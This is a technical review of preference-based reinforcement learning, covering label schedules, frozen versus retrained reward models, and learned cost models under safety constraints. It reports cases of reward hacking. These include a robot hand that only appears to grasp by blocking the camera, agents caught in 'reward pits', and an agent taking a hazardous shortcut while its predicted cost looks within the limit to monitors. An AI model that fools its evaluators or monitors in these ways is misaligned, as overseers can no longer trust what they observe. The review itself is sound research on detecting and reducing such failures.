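Labelers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, apparently to encourage it. But these preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior. Because the reward model receives only four steps at a time, an agent can keep earning the reward for exploring without making progress.

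Pong is a partial exception to the rule that more labels don't help. A few synthetic labels were enough for the agent to master the game. The agent did significantly better with the full 6,800 human labels than with half as many, but still clearly worse than with synthetic labels. Perhaps the larger set included enough clips of actual points to offset some of the preference for hits.

Differences between people's labels and the score can be harmless. In Qbert, human labels did not capture small details, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a clip, but over 1,000 steps the predicted reward still matched the score well.

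### The grasp that only looked like one

A labeler can also want the right thing but misjudge what is on the screen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work with DeepMind, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

From a single camera angle, a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it. New labels could not correct this error, because people would have misjudged the new clips in the same way. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

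According to the post, the method works only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what correct behavior looks like. That intuition can also be an advantage. The researchers used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour. They then spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

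### When people stop and training continues

Giving feedback takes people's time, so some systems collect it briefly and then let the agent train on the learned reward model. Ji and Chen (2025) tried to improve this second phase in *Pref-GUIDE*. They reused data from *GUIDE* (2024), a study in which 50 people each watched agents learn and rated their behavior continuously on a scale from −1 to 1. They rated for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. While people were rating them, the agents learned from both the ratings and the task's own sparse reward. The agents then trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other two tasks, with a reward model in place of the person.

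GUIDE fits its reward model directly to the ratings. Ji and Chen found that people often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behavior at different times. They suggest that people reward any attempt at first and later expect the agent to reach the goal. This drift is a problem for a continually retrained model too, because old and new labels may conflict even though the task has not changed.

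Ji and Chen therefore turned the ratings into preference labels by comparing only moments within the same five seconds, because a person's standards have little time to shift in that span. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which give 45 pairs. Two ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. Ten minutes of ratings yield roughly 10,800 distinct pairs, but none of them compares the agent's early behavior with its later behavior.

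They also tested a version that combines the judgments of all 50 people. It trains a separate reward model for each person, collects the models' votes on each pair, and fits a final model to the share of votes. Voting can cancel out one person's quirks, but it would preserve an error that most people share, such as a preference for hitting the ball.

Agents trained on individual preference models did significantly better than GUIDE's in all three tasks when the ratings came from the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests, such as lining up a ball with a target by eye. With ratings from all 50 people, these agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure hunt. The voting version did best with both groups. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat agents trained on a detailed reward that experts had designed.

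Ji and Chen show the results as learning curves and describe no collapse after the ratings stopped. But no agent kept receiving human ratings during the second phase, so the study only compares ways of fitting a frozen reward model and cannot show how much freezing hurts performance. The task's own reward probably also remained in use, which would limit how far an agent could drift.

The simulated walkers trained by Metcalf and colleagues had no such support during the 310,000 steps that followed the last of their ten rounds of labels. In total, 2,033 people took part in the labeling. Fifty of them judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The table gives the walkers' average return relative to an agent trained on the true reward:

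| Task | Labels | Through the last round | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | Human | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | Human | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Synthetic | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The walkers trained on human labels did not collapse after labeling ended, but they fell behind those trained on synthetic labels, most of all in standing. Their higher averages in the last column don't prove that they kept improving, since the earlier averages include their first clumsy attempts. Labeling stopped at the same step for both groups, so the stop cannot explain the gap by itself. The reward models fitted to human labels were apparently less reliable on behavior after that step. A run in which people kept labeling would show whether more labels could have closed the gap.

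Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people guide an agent well while its behavior is poor and less well once it resembles the target. After the first round, when both kinds of labeler had judged the same clips, human labels produced better policies in all three tasks. In walking, the policy trained on human labels reached 0.87, compared with 0.69 for synthetic labels. Metcalf and colleagues think human labels may have done better because people often rated two clips as equal, while the synthetic labeler always preferred one.

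Agreement among the labelers did not predict success. It rose from poor in the first round to moderate in the last, just before the walkers trained on human labels fell behind. In a separate test on first-round labels, training only on the pairs with the most agreement gave worse results in standing and walking than training on pairs chosen at random.

### Human labels for a stunt drone

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), a person labeled pairs of clips while a simulated drone learned to fly repeated vertical loops. The person judged 1,064 pairs and supplied 1,000 usable labels. Labeling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The researchers retrained the reward model each time new labels came in. Judging by their settings, they collected about 200 labels at the start and then ten after every 400,000 steps, so labeling continued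 through nearly all of the 30 million steps.

The resulting policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The same method taught the drone a vertical figure eight from human preferences, without a reward formula for the maneuver. These results show that one person can practically label over many rounds, but Merk and colleagues did not train an agent on a frozen reward model for comparison.

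Merk and colleagues compared the person's choices with a reward formula for the loops that the same person had written. Leaving out ties, the two agreed on only 60.7% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. If they are right, treating every disagreement as a labeling mistake would greatly overstate the error rate. However, they had only one labeler and report no test of whether this person would judge the same pair the same way twice, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency.

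The formula also measures things that a viewer cannot easily see. It penalizes rapid changes in the drone's control commands, and Merk and colleagues note that people can see the path of a flight but not how fast the drone rotates or how much energy it uses. Christiano and colleagues had removed penalties for large motor forces from their robot tasks for the same reason. The camera angle also affects how people judge a flight, just as it made the robot hand's pose look like a grasp. Merk and colleagues propose showing labelers several views at once, along with information about the controls.

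## How much online labeling the experiments used

People can compare only so many clips, so researchers using online labeling have to decide how many comparisons to ask for, when to ask and which clips to show. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. That was more than the computing for one Atari run, which cost about $25, even though labelers saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

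### Why the labeling slows down

In the 2017 robot tasks, once the untrained policy has supplied its quarter of the comparisons, the labeling rate at frame T is proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}$$

so it falls to half its starting value after 2 million frames and to a third after 4 million. The Atari runs start with 500 comparisons and use 5 million in place of 2 million, which makes the rate fall more slowly.

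Christiano and colleagues call the declining labeling rate "label annealing". It is a compromise between early labels, which keep the agent from settling on a bad policy, and later ones, which cover the new states it reaches. The 2017 ablations don't include a run with a steady labeling rate, so they can't show whether the decline helps.

Lee and colleagues tested the timing of labels in B-Pref, using the PEBBLE algorithm and an error-free synthetic labeler. Their steady schedule collects the same number of comparisons in every session. A declining schedule starts with twice as many and a growing one with half as many, but the total is the same for all three. Over ten runs per schedule, neither alternative brought a big gain in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues judged both less effective than the steady schedule. Labels keep arriving under all three schedules, so the result doesn't show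 that early labels can replace late ones. It also may not apply to Atari, because PEBBLE's exploration phase probably makes its early labels more informative than labels on an untrained Atari player's behavior.

The limit of 3,000 stored labels in the 2017 Atari runs also gives new behavior more weight. If the labeling follows the formula exactly and each frame counts as one agent step, the store in a run with 5,500 labels fills up after about 11.6 million of the 50 million steps, and the last clip of untrained play drops out at about 16 million. At the end of the run, about 14% of the stored labels come from the last 10 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label in 2018, and the same calculation gives a share of about 8% for their runs.

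### The 2018 schedule in numbers

Ibarz and colleagues also began with 500 labels. They spread another 6,300 over 50 million steps, at a rate "roughly proportional" to the Atari formula of 2017. Adding up the formula over the whole run turns it into label counts. With T in millions of steps,

$$\int_0^{50}\frac{5}{T+5}\,dT = 5\ln 11 \approx 12.0$$

so the run receives as many online labels as 12 million steps at the starting rate would bring. The starting rate is therefore about 525 labels per million steps, or 52 per iteration of 100,000 steps. Half the online labels have arrived when ln((T + 5)/5) reaches half of ln 11, which happens at about 11.6 million steps.

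The figures below are arithmetic from an approximate schedule, not counts that the paper reports:

| Steps completed | New comparisons per 100,000 steps | Online labels so far | Share of new play that labelers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 0 | 2.6% |
| 5 million | 26 | 1,820 | 1.3% |
| 11.6 million | 16 | 3,150 | 0.8% |
| 25 million | 9 | 4,710 | 0.4% |
| 50 million | 5 | 6,300 | 0.2% |

The decline in labeling makes a new exploit harder to catch. An exploit that appears in 1% of clips has a 35% chance of appearing in none of the 104 clips labeled in the first iteration, and a 90% chance of appearing in none of the ten or so labeled in the last.

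Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so all 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.68% of the agent's experience. Labeling them takes about nine hours at the 750 labels per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. The demonstrations took much less time, with recordings that last between 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 minutes for Qbert at normal game speed.

### Fewer labels, game by game

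Ibarz and colleagues also ran the experiment with the whole schedule, including the first batch, cut to a half, a quarter and a sixth. This gave totals of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. How much the extra labels helped depended on the game and on whether the agent had demonstrations:

| Game | Effect of more synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Qbert | Higher scores if the agent has demonstrations |
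| BeamRider | Higher scores with demonstrations; without them, the best scores come with few labels |
| Enduro | Higher scores only without demonstrations |
| Pong | Very few labels are enough |
| Breakout, Seaquest | No clear trend |

Enduro is the exception because the demonstrator played worse than the trained agents, so copying the demonstrations held the agent back. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could send the ball through a gap to bounce around behind the wall, a trick the demonstrations did not show.

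In seven of the nine games, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat an agent that only imitated the demonstrations. More labels did not always make up for missing demonstrations. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels outscored an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

Without demonstrations, halving the labels from 6,800 to 3,400 lowered the average Breakout score from about 100 to 40. But the average score rose from 3,000 to 4,000 in BeamRider and from 5,800 to 7,800 in Qbert. With three runs per setting, some of these differences are probably noise. In the 2017 experiments, which used a different learning algorithm, cutting the labels from 5,500 to 3,300 lowered the Qbert score from 13,000 to 5,000 and left the BeamRider, Breakout and Pong scores unchanged.

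The benefit was clearer on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues tried 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, and agents trained with 1,400 did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also rewards behavior that usually leads to reward.

### Total labels and the moment labeling stops

The Atari sweep varies the number of labels per run, but labeling continues to the end of every run. Someone who could collect only 3,150 online labels, half of the full 6,300, could either halve the labeling rate throughout or keep the full rate and stop after 11.6 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues tested only the lower rate. Stopping early would leave the agent training on a frozen reward model for more than 38 million steps, and a good score with 3,400 labels spread over the whole run is no evidence that stopping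 early would work.

A brief search found no experiment that varies only when labeling stops. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues instead varied the number of labels per session so that labeling in a given task always stopped at the same episode.

The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained simulated robots with different label totals. In a walking task, the average return rose from 672 with 60 labels to 803 with 100 and 862 with 150. In a running task, it rose from 529 with 60 labels to 653 with 100, but was 648 with 140. Agents with more labels apparently also received them over a longer period. The standard setting for both tasks is ten labels every 20,000 steps, so if that stayed the same, 60 labels would last about 120,000 steps and 150 would last about 300,000. These results therefore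 cannot separate the benefit of extra labels from the benefit of labeling for longer.

Hu and colleagues also report that in two tasks with a four-legged robot, their agent at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once labeling stopped. When labeling continued throughout the run, the agent often learned faster than the true-reward agent, and in one of these tasks it reached a higher score. This fits the idea that a frozen reward model holds an agent back, but the runs with continued labeling also used more labels.

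A cleaner test would copy a run at a chosen step and continue it in three ways. One copy would get no further labels, another would get labels on its current behavior, and the third would get the same number of new labels on clips from before the split. If the second copy did better than the third, the difference would come from labeling current behavior, not from having more labels. Repeating the test at several points in training would show how late new labels still help.

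### Disagreement or chance

Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree is one way to avoid wasting the labeler's time on comparisons with an obvious answer. Suppose three models predict that the labeler will prefer the first clip with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Any answer will contradict at least one of them, so the comparison is informative. If all three predict 0.5, each is as uncertain as it can be, but they don't disagree. Selecting by entropy, which measures how close a single model's prediction is to even odds, would pick this pair.

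The evidence on selecting pairs by disagreement is mixed. It hurt performance in some of the 2017 tasks and did not help in the 2018 Atari experiments, where it also slowed reward model updates. But when Lee and colleagues used 2,000 labels to train a four-legged robot to walk, selecting by disagreement or entropy led to higher returns than random selection. The selected pairs contained more ties than random pairs did, so they must have been informative despite the ties. Choosing pairs that are as different from one another as possible did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

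These results concern the agent's final performance, not how quickly labels expose an exploit. Selecting by disagreement may be a poor way to find exploits. If all the models overrate a near miss by the same amount, their ratings don't differ, so this method doesn't select it. With random selection from recent play, labelers see the near miss in proportion to how often the agent performs it.

Longer clips also get more out of each comparison. Christiano and colleagues found them more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

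### Clips near the current policy

Hu and colleagues argue that comparisons chosen to be informative give weak results because they often concern behavior the agent no longer shows, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. They first demonstrated it in a simple navigation task, in which an agent moved across a square from one point to another and a synthetic labeler preferred paths that stayed closer to the goal. The whole run used only eight comparisons between five-step clips. When clips were selected from all of the agent's experience, either at random or by disagreement, most came from places the current policy no longer visited. An agent whose labels covered only its recent behavior learned much faster.

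Hu and colleagues support the idea with a short calculation. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the states and actions of the current policy, and γ the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. The agent also has to estimate the total future reward of its actions, and this estimate has an error α of its own, even relative to the learned reward. The average error relative to the true reward is then at most

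$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

Under this bound, with γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add as much as 1 to the error in the agent's estimates. Hu and colleagues offer the bound as intuition, not as a tight limit. It covers only the current policy, so it does not bound errors on behavior that the agent might try next.

Their method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), changes three things in PEBBLE:

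- In most tasks, labelers compare randomly chosen clips from the ten most recent recordings of the agent's behavior. In the same settings, PEBBLE chooses from the latest 100.
- While labeling continues, half of the experience that the agent learns from is recent.
- The software cuts each labeled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips and gives them all the original label.

The researchers tested QPA on nine robot tasks, with five runs each and an error-free synthetic labeler. Both methods received the same number of labels. The table gives the average return in the six movement tasks, with the standard deviation across runs:

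| Task | Labels | Trained on the true reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 832 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 925 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 |

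QPA had the higher average in every task, but its gain was large compared with the spread between runs only in the two walker tasks. In three tasks where a robot arm opens or unlocks things, QPA's success rate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher, but the standard deviations were as large as 43 points.

Because QPA combines three changes, the table doesn't isolate the effect of how clips were chosen. Hu and colleagues therefore added only the recent-clip rule to PEBBLE, and performance improved considerably in walking, running and the cheetah task. When they drew 20% or 50% of QPA's comparisons from the full store of experience, performance fell. Choosing clips from the latest 50 recordings instead of the latest ten gave worse results for the running four-legged robot. But a very small pool was not always better, perhaps because its clips were too similar.

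Misalignment cannot explain every failure of disagreement-based selection. Hu and colleagues include the 2018 Atari results among the puzzling cases, but the clips in those experiments came from the latest iteration, so random selection was already close to the current policy. Disagreement-based selection probably drew on the same recent clips, and it still brought no benefit. Hu and colleagues also point out that misalignment does not arise in methods that learn only from fresh experience, such as the 2017 one.

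Labeling only recent behavior helps the agent being trained, but it may leave too few labels on clumsy movement for a new agent to learn from the frozen model, as McKinney and colleagues suspected in HalfCheetah. QPA keeps its older labels, so it has some on early behavior, but it never collects more on stages that the agent passed through quickly. Training new agents on QPA's final reward models would show whether this does any harm.

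### How far label counts have fallen

Comparing label counts across papers is difficult because tasks, algorithms and measures of success differ. Lee and colleagues meant their B-Pref benchmark to solve this problem. They chose two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, gave every method the same maximum number of labels, and varied that maximum to see how efficiently each method used them. Hu and colleagues and Metcalf and colleagues both built on B-Pref's code. Unlike the Atari games in which frozen reward models failed, the benchmark's tasks use sensor readings instead of images and reward the agent at nearly every step. B-Pref also measures only the agent that trains alongside the reward model, not whether a new agent could learn from that reward model.

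Metcalf and colleagues reduced the need for labels by also training part of the reward model on unlabeled experience. This part learns to predict an internal summary of the next state from the current state and action, for which the agent's own experience supplies the answers. A simple final layer then turns what the network has learned into a reward, so the preference labels have much less to teach. The paper claims that 50 labels on three tasks give the same performance as 500 with earlier methods. Its own results support a slightly weaker claim. The table gives average return relative to an agent trained on the true reward, over ten runs, and the last column uses whichever of the method's two variants did better:

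| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | New method, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

With a tenth of the labels, the new method beat PEBBLE on the four-legged robot and came fairly close on the other two. But one variant scored only 0.31 on the four-legged robot with 50 labels, below PEBBLE, and the other collapsed in both robot-arm tasks even with 10,000 labels. According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers 83% of the true-reward performance in one task. But the only matching score with 50 labels in the paper's table is from a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates perform.

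A more recent method, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, deals with two errors that become worse when labels are scarce. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, start from the observation that the usual loss never stops rewarding a larger gap between two clips. If the labeler chose the first clip, the loss keeps falling as its predicted reward rises, so a model with few labels becomes overconfident about them. STAR replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε and the label 0 with ε, where ε is a small number. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the clips' total rewards is

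$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 0.1, the best gap is about 2.2, and training shrinks larger gaps. The 2017 allowance for random answers does not set a best gap. Lee and colleagues had tried the same kind of label smoothing in B-Pref to deal with wrong labels, but it did not help. It serves a different purpose in STAR, where the synthetic labeler makes no mistakes.

STAR also changes how the agent learns, because errors in the reward model can make the agent overestimate the value of actions it has never tried. STAR computes a second, more cautious estimate from stored experience alone and penalizes the policy for moving too far from the actions that score highly under this estimate.

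Bai and colleagues used 100 to 4,000 labels per task and report an average score of 0.94 across six tasks, where 1 is the score of an agent trained on the true reward. Meta-Reward-Net averaged 0.70 and PEBBLE 0.53 with the same labels. The cheetah task and two of the three robot-arm tasks used only 100 labels each. The averages come from five runs per task. The online comparison does not include QPA or the dynamics-aware method, so it doesn't show which of the newer approaches needs the fewest labels.

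## Learned cost models in constrained reinforcement learning

Designers can also separate safety from the reward by giving the agent a cost limit. A network that learns this cost from labels is subject to the same distribution shift as a reward model. At least one experiment, from 2026, compares a frozen cost model directly with a retrained one. Retraining did better, but the experiment covers only two tasks, so most of the case against frozen cost models is based on theory and on analogy with reward models.

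### The limit and the multiplier

In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With a learned cost model, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\hat C}(\pi)\le d$$

where J_R is the expected total reward per episode, J_Ĉ is the expected total predicted cost, and d is the limit. A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how many points of reward one unit of cost is worth. The agent maximizes J_R − λJ_Ĉ, and after each batch of episodes the software updates the multiplier:

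$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_{\hat C}-d)\big)$$

With a limit d of 10 and a step size η of 0.05, an average predicted cost of 30 raises λ by 1, and an average of 0 lowers it by 0.5. Once λ reaches zero, the agent ignores cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses this rule with d set to zero, because its cost model learns the limit along with the cost.

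The update does not use the true cost, so a harm that the cost model misses does not raise the multiplier, however often it occurs.

### A shortcut that the cost model misses

In an invented example, a delivery robot has a limit of 10 and a choice of two routes. The labels contain no trips through the hazard, and the cost model predicts 0 for it:

| Route | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
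| Around the hazard | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut through the hazard | 100 | 25 | 0 |

The agent takes the shortcut in every episode. The average predicted cost is 0, which is 10 units below the limit, so λ falls to zero. The constraint appears satisfied to anyone monitoring predicted cost, although the true cost is 25, two and a half times the limit.

Labeling those trips helps only if refitting raises their predicted cost above the limit of 10. A predicted cost of 8 changes nothing. At 12.5, half the true value, the agent can still take the shortcut in 80% of episodes, which gives an average predicted cost of exactly 10 but an average true cost of 20. With the correct prediction of 25, λ climbs toward 0.8, where the penalty cancels the 20 extra points of reward. The best policy within the limit then takes the shortcut in 40% of episodes. Even a perfect cost model allows some harm under a limit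 of 10, so designers who want none have to set the limit to zero.

The scale of the predictions matters more for costs than for rewards, because an agent can do twice the permitted harm if every predicted cost is halved. The same error in predicted rewards doesn't change which policy is best.

Comparing predicted and true cost on the states the agent visits would reveal the problem. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports such a check for simulated robots with a cost on speed. In one task, the true cost stayed at zero for about 400,000 interactions. The cost predictor gave no false positives during that time and predicted costs once they began. However, it had learned from costs that the simulator supplied. The check also doesn't cover the paper's rare, irreversible cost, the loss of a unit in a combat game, which is closer to what safety limits are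 usually meant to prevent.

### Safe routes that look dangerous

If the example had a third route with a reward of 95, a true cost of 0 and a predicted cost of 30, an agent under a limit of zero would learn to avoid it. Labelers would then see no clips of the route, so the error in its predicted cost could last indefinitely. The agent would give up 15 points per episode for no gain in safety. A limit of 10 would leave some chance of correcting the error, since the agent could take the route in a third of its episodes and still satisfy the predicted constraint.

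In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) found that the agent became overly cautious when they kept only the latest 100,000 steps of feedback, about two rounds' worth. They suspect that the cost model forgot what it had learned from the discarded labels, and that the agent then avoided regions where the model overestimated cost, so no new feedback corrected those estimates. In their explanation, the agent still visited regions where the model underestimated cost, and received feedback there. The experiment varied only how much feedback they stored, so it can't separate the effects of forgetting and avoidance.

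Retraining a cost model on labels of current behavior therefore tends to correct its dangerous errors and leave its overcautious ones, which is safer than the reverse. A frozen cost model keeps both kinds of error.

### Costs learned from feedback on successive policies

Chirra and colleagues assume a known reward and a known limit, and learn only the cost. In each round, the current policy acts, an evaluator labels some of the new episodes, and the cost model trains on all the feedback collected so far. The policy then trains on the predicted costs, using a Lagrange multiplier. In their experiments, the evaluator was a synthetic labeler that used the true cost.

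The evaluator divides an episode into segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Every state in the segment inherits that label. If a state and action appear g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of the probability that they are safe is

$$\frac{g}{g+b}$$

and the model assigns a cost of 1 if this is below one half. A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so the model always flags it. A harmless state that appears in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones gets 0.4, and the model flags it too. All the errors are therefore overestimates, and Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy within the limit on learned cost is also within the limit on true cost. But the proof assumes that every state has appeared in the feedback. The unlabeled shortcut breaks that assumption.

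To get closer to full coverage, the method sends an episode to the evaluator only if it contains enough states that have no counterpart in the labeled data. Hashing groups similar states so that they can be counted. As the agent's behavior settles, fewer episodes qualify and labeling tapers off. The cost model ends up nearly frozen, but only once the agent has mostly stopped reaching new states, when freezing should do the least harm. However, the novelty test uses only states, so a dangerous new action in a familiar state might not trigger a query.

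With about 1,950 queries, this rule did better than choosing episodes at random or by the cost model's uncertainty, even though the alternatives were allowed 2,000. Chirra and colleagues ran each version three times. They also found that the cost model was less accurate on novel episodes than on familiar ones, which is the assumption behind the rule.

The main experiments cover 11 benchmark tasks with six runs each. Some have a speed or position limit that the agent should never break, and others allow a certain number of collisions per episode. The table gives five of them, with the best run of a standard algorithm that knows the true cost for comparison:

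| Task | Episodes labeled | Labels per episode | Return, learned cost | Return, known cost | True cost with the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 1 | 2,113 | 2,787 | Violation in 0.06% of steps |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1 | 2,783 | 2,947 | Violation in 0.05% of steps |
| Point Circle | 890 | 1 | 36.4 | 45.3 | Violation in 1.9% of steps |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 (limit 40) |
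| Car Goal | 3,867 | 1,000 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 (limit 40) |

Two competing methods received feedback on every episode and mostly did worse. In HalfCheetah, one exceeded the speed limit in 59% of steps, while the other never did but had a return of only 257.

The obstacle tasks needed a label for every state, because the agent touches an obstacle so briefly that a label on a long segment barely helps identify the unsafe moment. For Point Goal, that comes to about 7.9 million labels, so many that only a program could supply them. Li and colleagues later ran the same algorithm on a Goal task with coarser labels. With a cost limit of 20, the predicted cost averaged about 90, while the true cost averaged about 8. The agent earned a return of 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent trained on the true cost. Li and colleagues describe their baselines as fully online, so continued labeling did not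 prevent this overestimate.

None of the runs by Chirra and colleagues used labels gathered only once, but they did test a finished cost model on a new agent, much like the relearner test for reward models. They trained the cost model with a simple robot called Point, froze it, and used it to train Doggo, a robot that is harder to control. To allow this transfer, they gave the cost model information only about the surroundings, not the robot's own body. In the Goal task, Doggo had an average true cost of 37.3 with the frozen model and 40.9 with the true cost, against a limit of 40. Its return was somewhat lower with the frozen model, at 1.20 against 1.45. In the Circle task, the frozen model also led to fewer violations and a lower return. A frozen cost model can therefore work well for a new agent if its labels covered the hazards, though this evidence comes from only three runs per task.

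### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Cost models can also be trained on the behavior of an expert who obeys the constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define this field as inferring from recordings of experts' behavior the implicit constraints they follow. These methods usually start from a known reward. If an expert takes a long route when a shorter one would earn more reward, the shorter route probably violates a constraint.

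Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to neural networks and continuous control. Their constraint network gives each state and action a value ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The agent trains to maximize reward while staying within the current constraints. The network then moves in the direction

$$\text{average over the expert of } \nabla\log\zeta\;-\;\text{average over the current agent of } \nabla\log\zeta$$

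which raises ζ for what the expert does and lowers it for what the agent does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. If the agent takes the shortcut and the expert never does, the shortcut becomes forbidden, and the agent has to find another way to earn reward. The next update then compares the expert with that new behavior. An extra term in the loss favors the fewest constraints that explain the demonstrations, since otherwise the network might forbid everything the expert happened not to do.

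Retraining is thus part of the procedure. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes the method as alternating between policy training and constraint updates. Every round uses the same demonstrations, so no labeler has to judge the agent's new behavior.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In a grid world, the agent was supposed to drive around a track and collect rewards from marked tiles, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the agent earned reward for distance in any direction, and the hidden constraint kept it from going too far backward, which is easier than going forward. The agents matched the expert's performance with 1 expert recording in the grid world, 10 in HalfCheetah and 45 in Ant. The paper plots the violation rate but doesn't give the numbers.

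A simpler baseline, a classifier that separates expert behavior from the agent's, did much worse. Anwar and colleagues don't say whether they refitted this classifier as the agent changed, so its poor result isn't evidence against freezing. Another of their experiments examined stale data more closely. To save time, they updated the constraints several times on one batch of the agent's behavior, reweighted the batch to account for the changed constraints, and stopped when the estimated policy had moved too far from the policy that produced the batch. In HalfCheetah, both the reweighting and the early stopping were important to success.

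They also froze the constraints learned with Ant and trained two new agents on them, a Point robot with a different reward and an Ant with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as experts. A second baseline, adapted from an imitation-learning method, had matched the main method with its original agent. But its frozen constraints were so restrictive that the new agents earned less reward than agents trained without constraints, though the new agents committed no violations. McKinney and colleagues later found a similar gap between samplers and relearners.

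### A frozen cost model against a retrained one

Li and colleagues test this directly by learning costs from preferences. Their labeler compares two episodes and also marks each as safe or unsafe. The safety labels are necessary because comparisons alone do not show where the limit lies. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes separate safety judgments as unrealistic and studies preferences that mix several unknown aims.

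Even with both labels, a model that ranks and classifies every episode correctly can misjudge whether the constraint is satisfied. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20. Nine episodes each have a true cost of 10, and a tenth, in which a first collision leads to many more, has a cost of 200. The average is 29, which is over the limit. If the model predicts −1 for each safe episode and +3 for the unsafe one, with zero as its limit, it classifies every episode correctly, but its average prediction is −0.6, so the constraint appears satisfied.

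Li and colleagues saw this pattern in a baseline that fits costs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. In the Button task, where a robot must press the right button without hitting anything, the baseline's predicted cost averaged −0.5, within the limit of 0, but its true cost was 50.8, above the limit of 40. Their own method trains the cost model to predict costs above zero by a margin for unsafe episodes, which raises its predictions for the worst ones.

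They then fit the cost model in two stages. It first trains on 18,000 queries about recorded episodes, and another 2,000 queries cover the agent's behavior while the policy trains. To measure what the second stage adds, they also trained agents on a cost model that stayed frozen after the first. The table gives the true cost per episode, with the variation that the paper reports:

| Task | Limit | Frozen after the first stage | Refitted during training | Agent trained on the true cost |
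|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 22.7 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 2.0 | 20.7 ± 1.9 |
| Push | 35 | 37.5 ± 5.0 | 34.9 ± 3.1 | 36.2 ± 5.0 |

In both tasks, the agent exceeded the limit on average with the frozen model and stayed within it with the retrained one. It also earned slightly more reward with the frozen model, as expected of an agent that takes more risks. But the difference is clear only in Goal, because in Push the ranges overlap and even the agent trained on the true cost slightly exceeded the limit.

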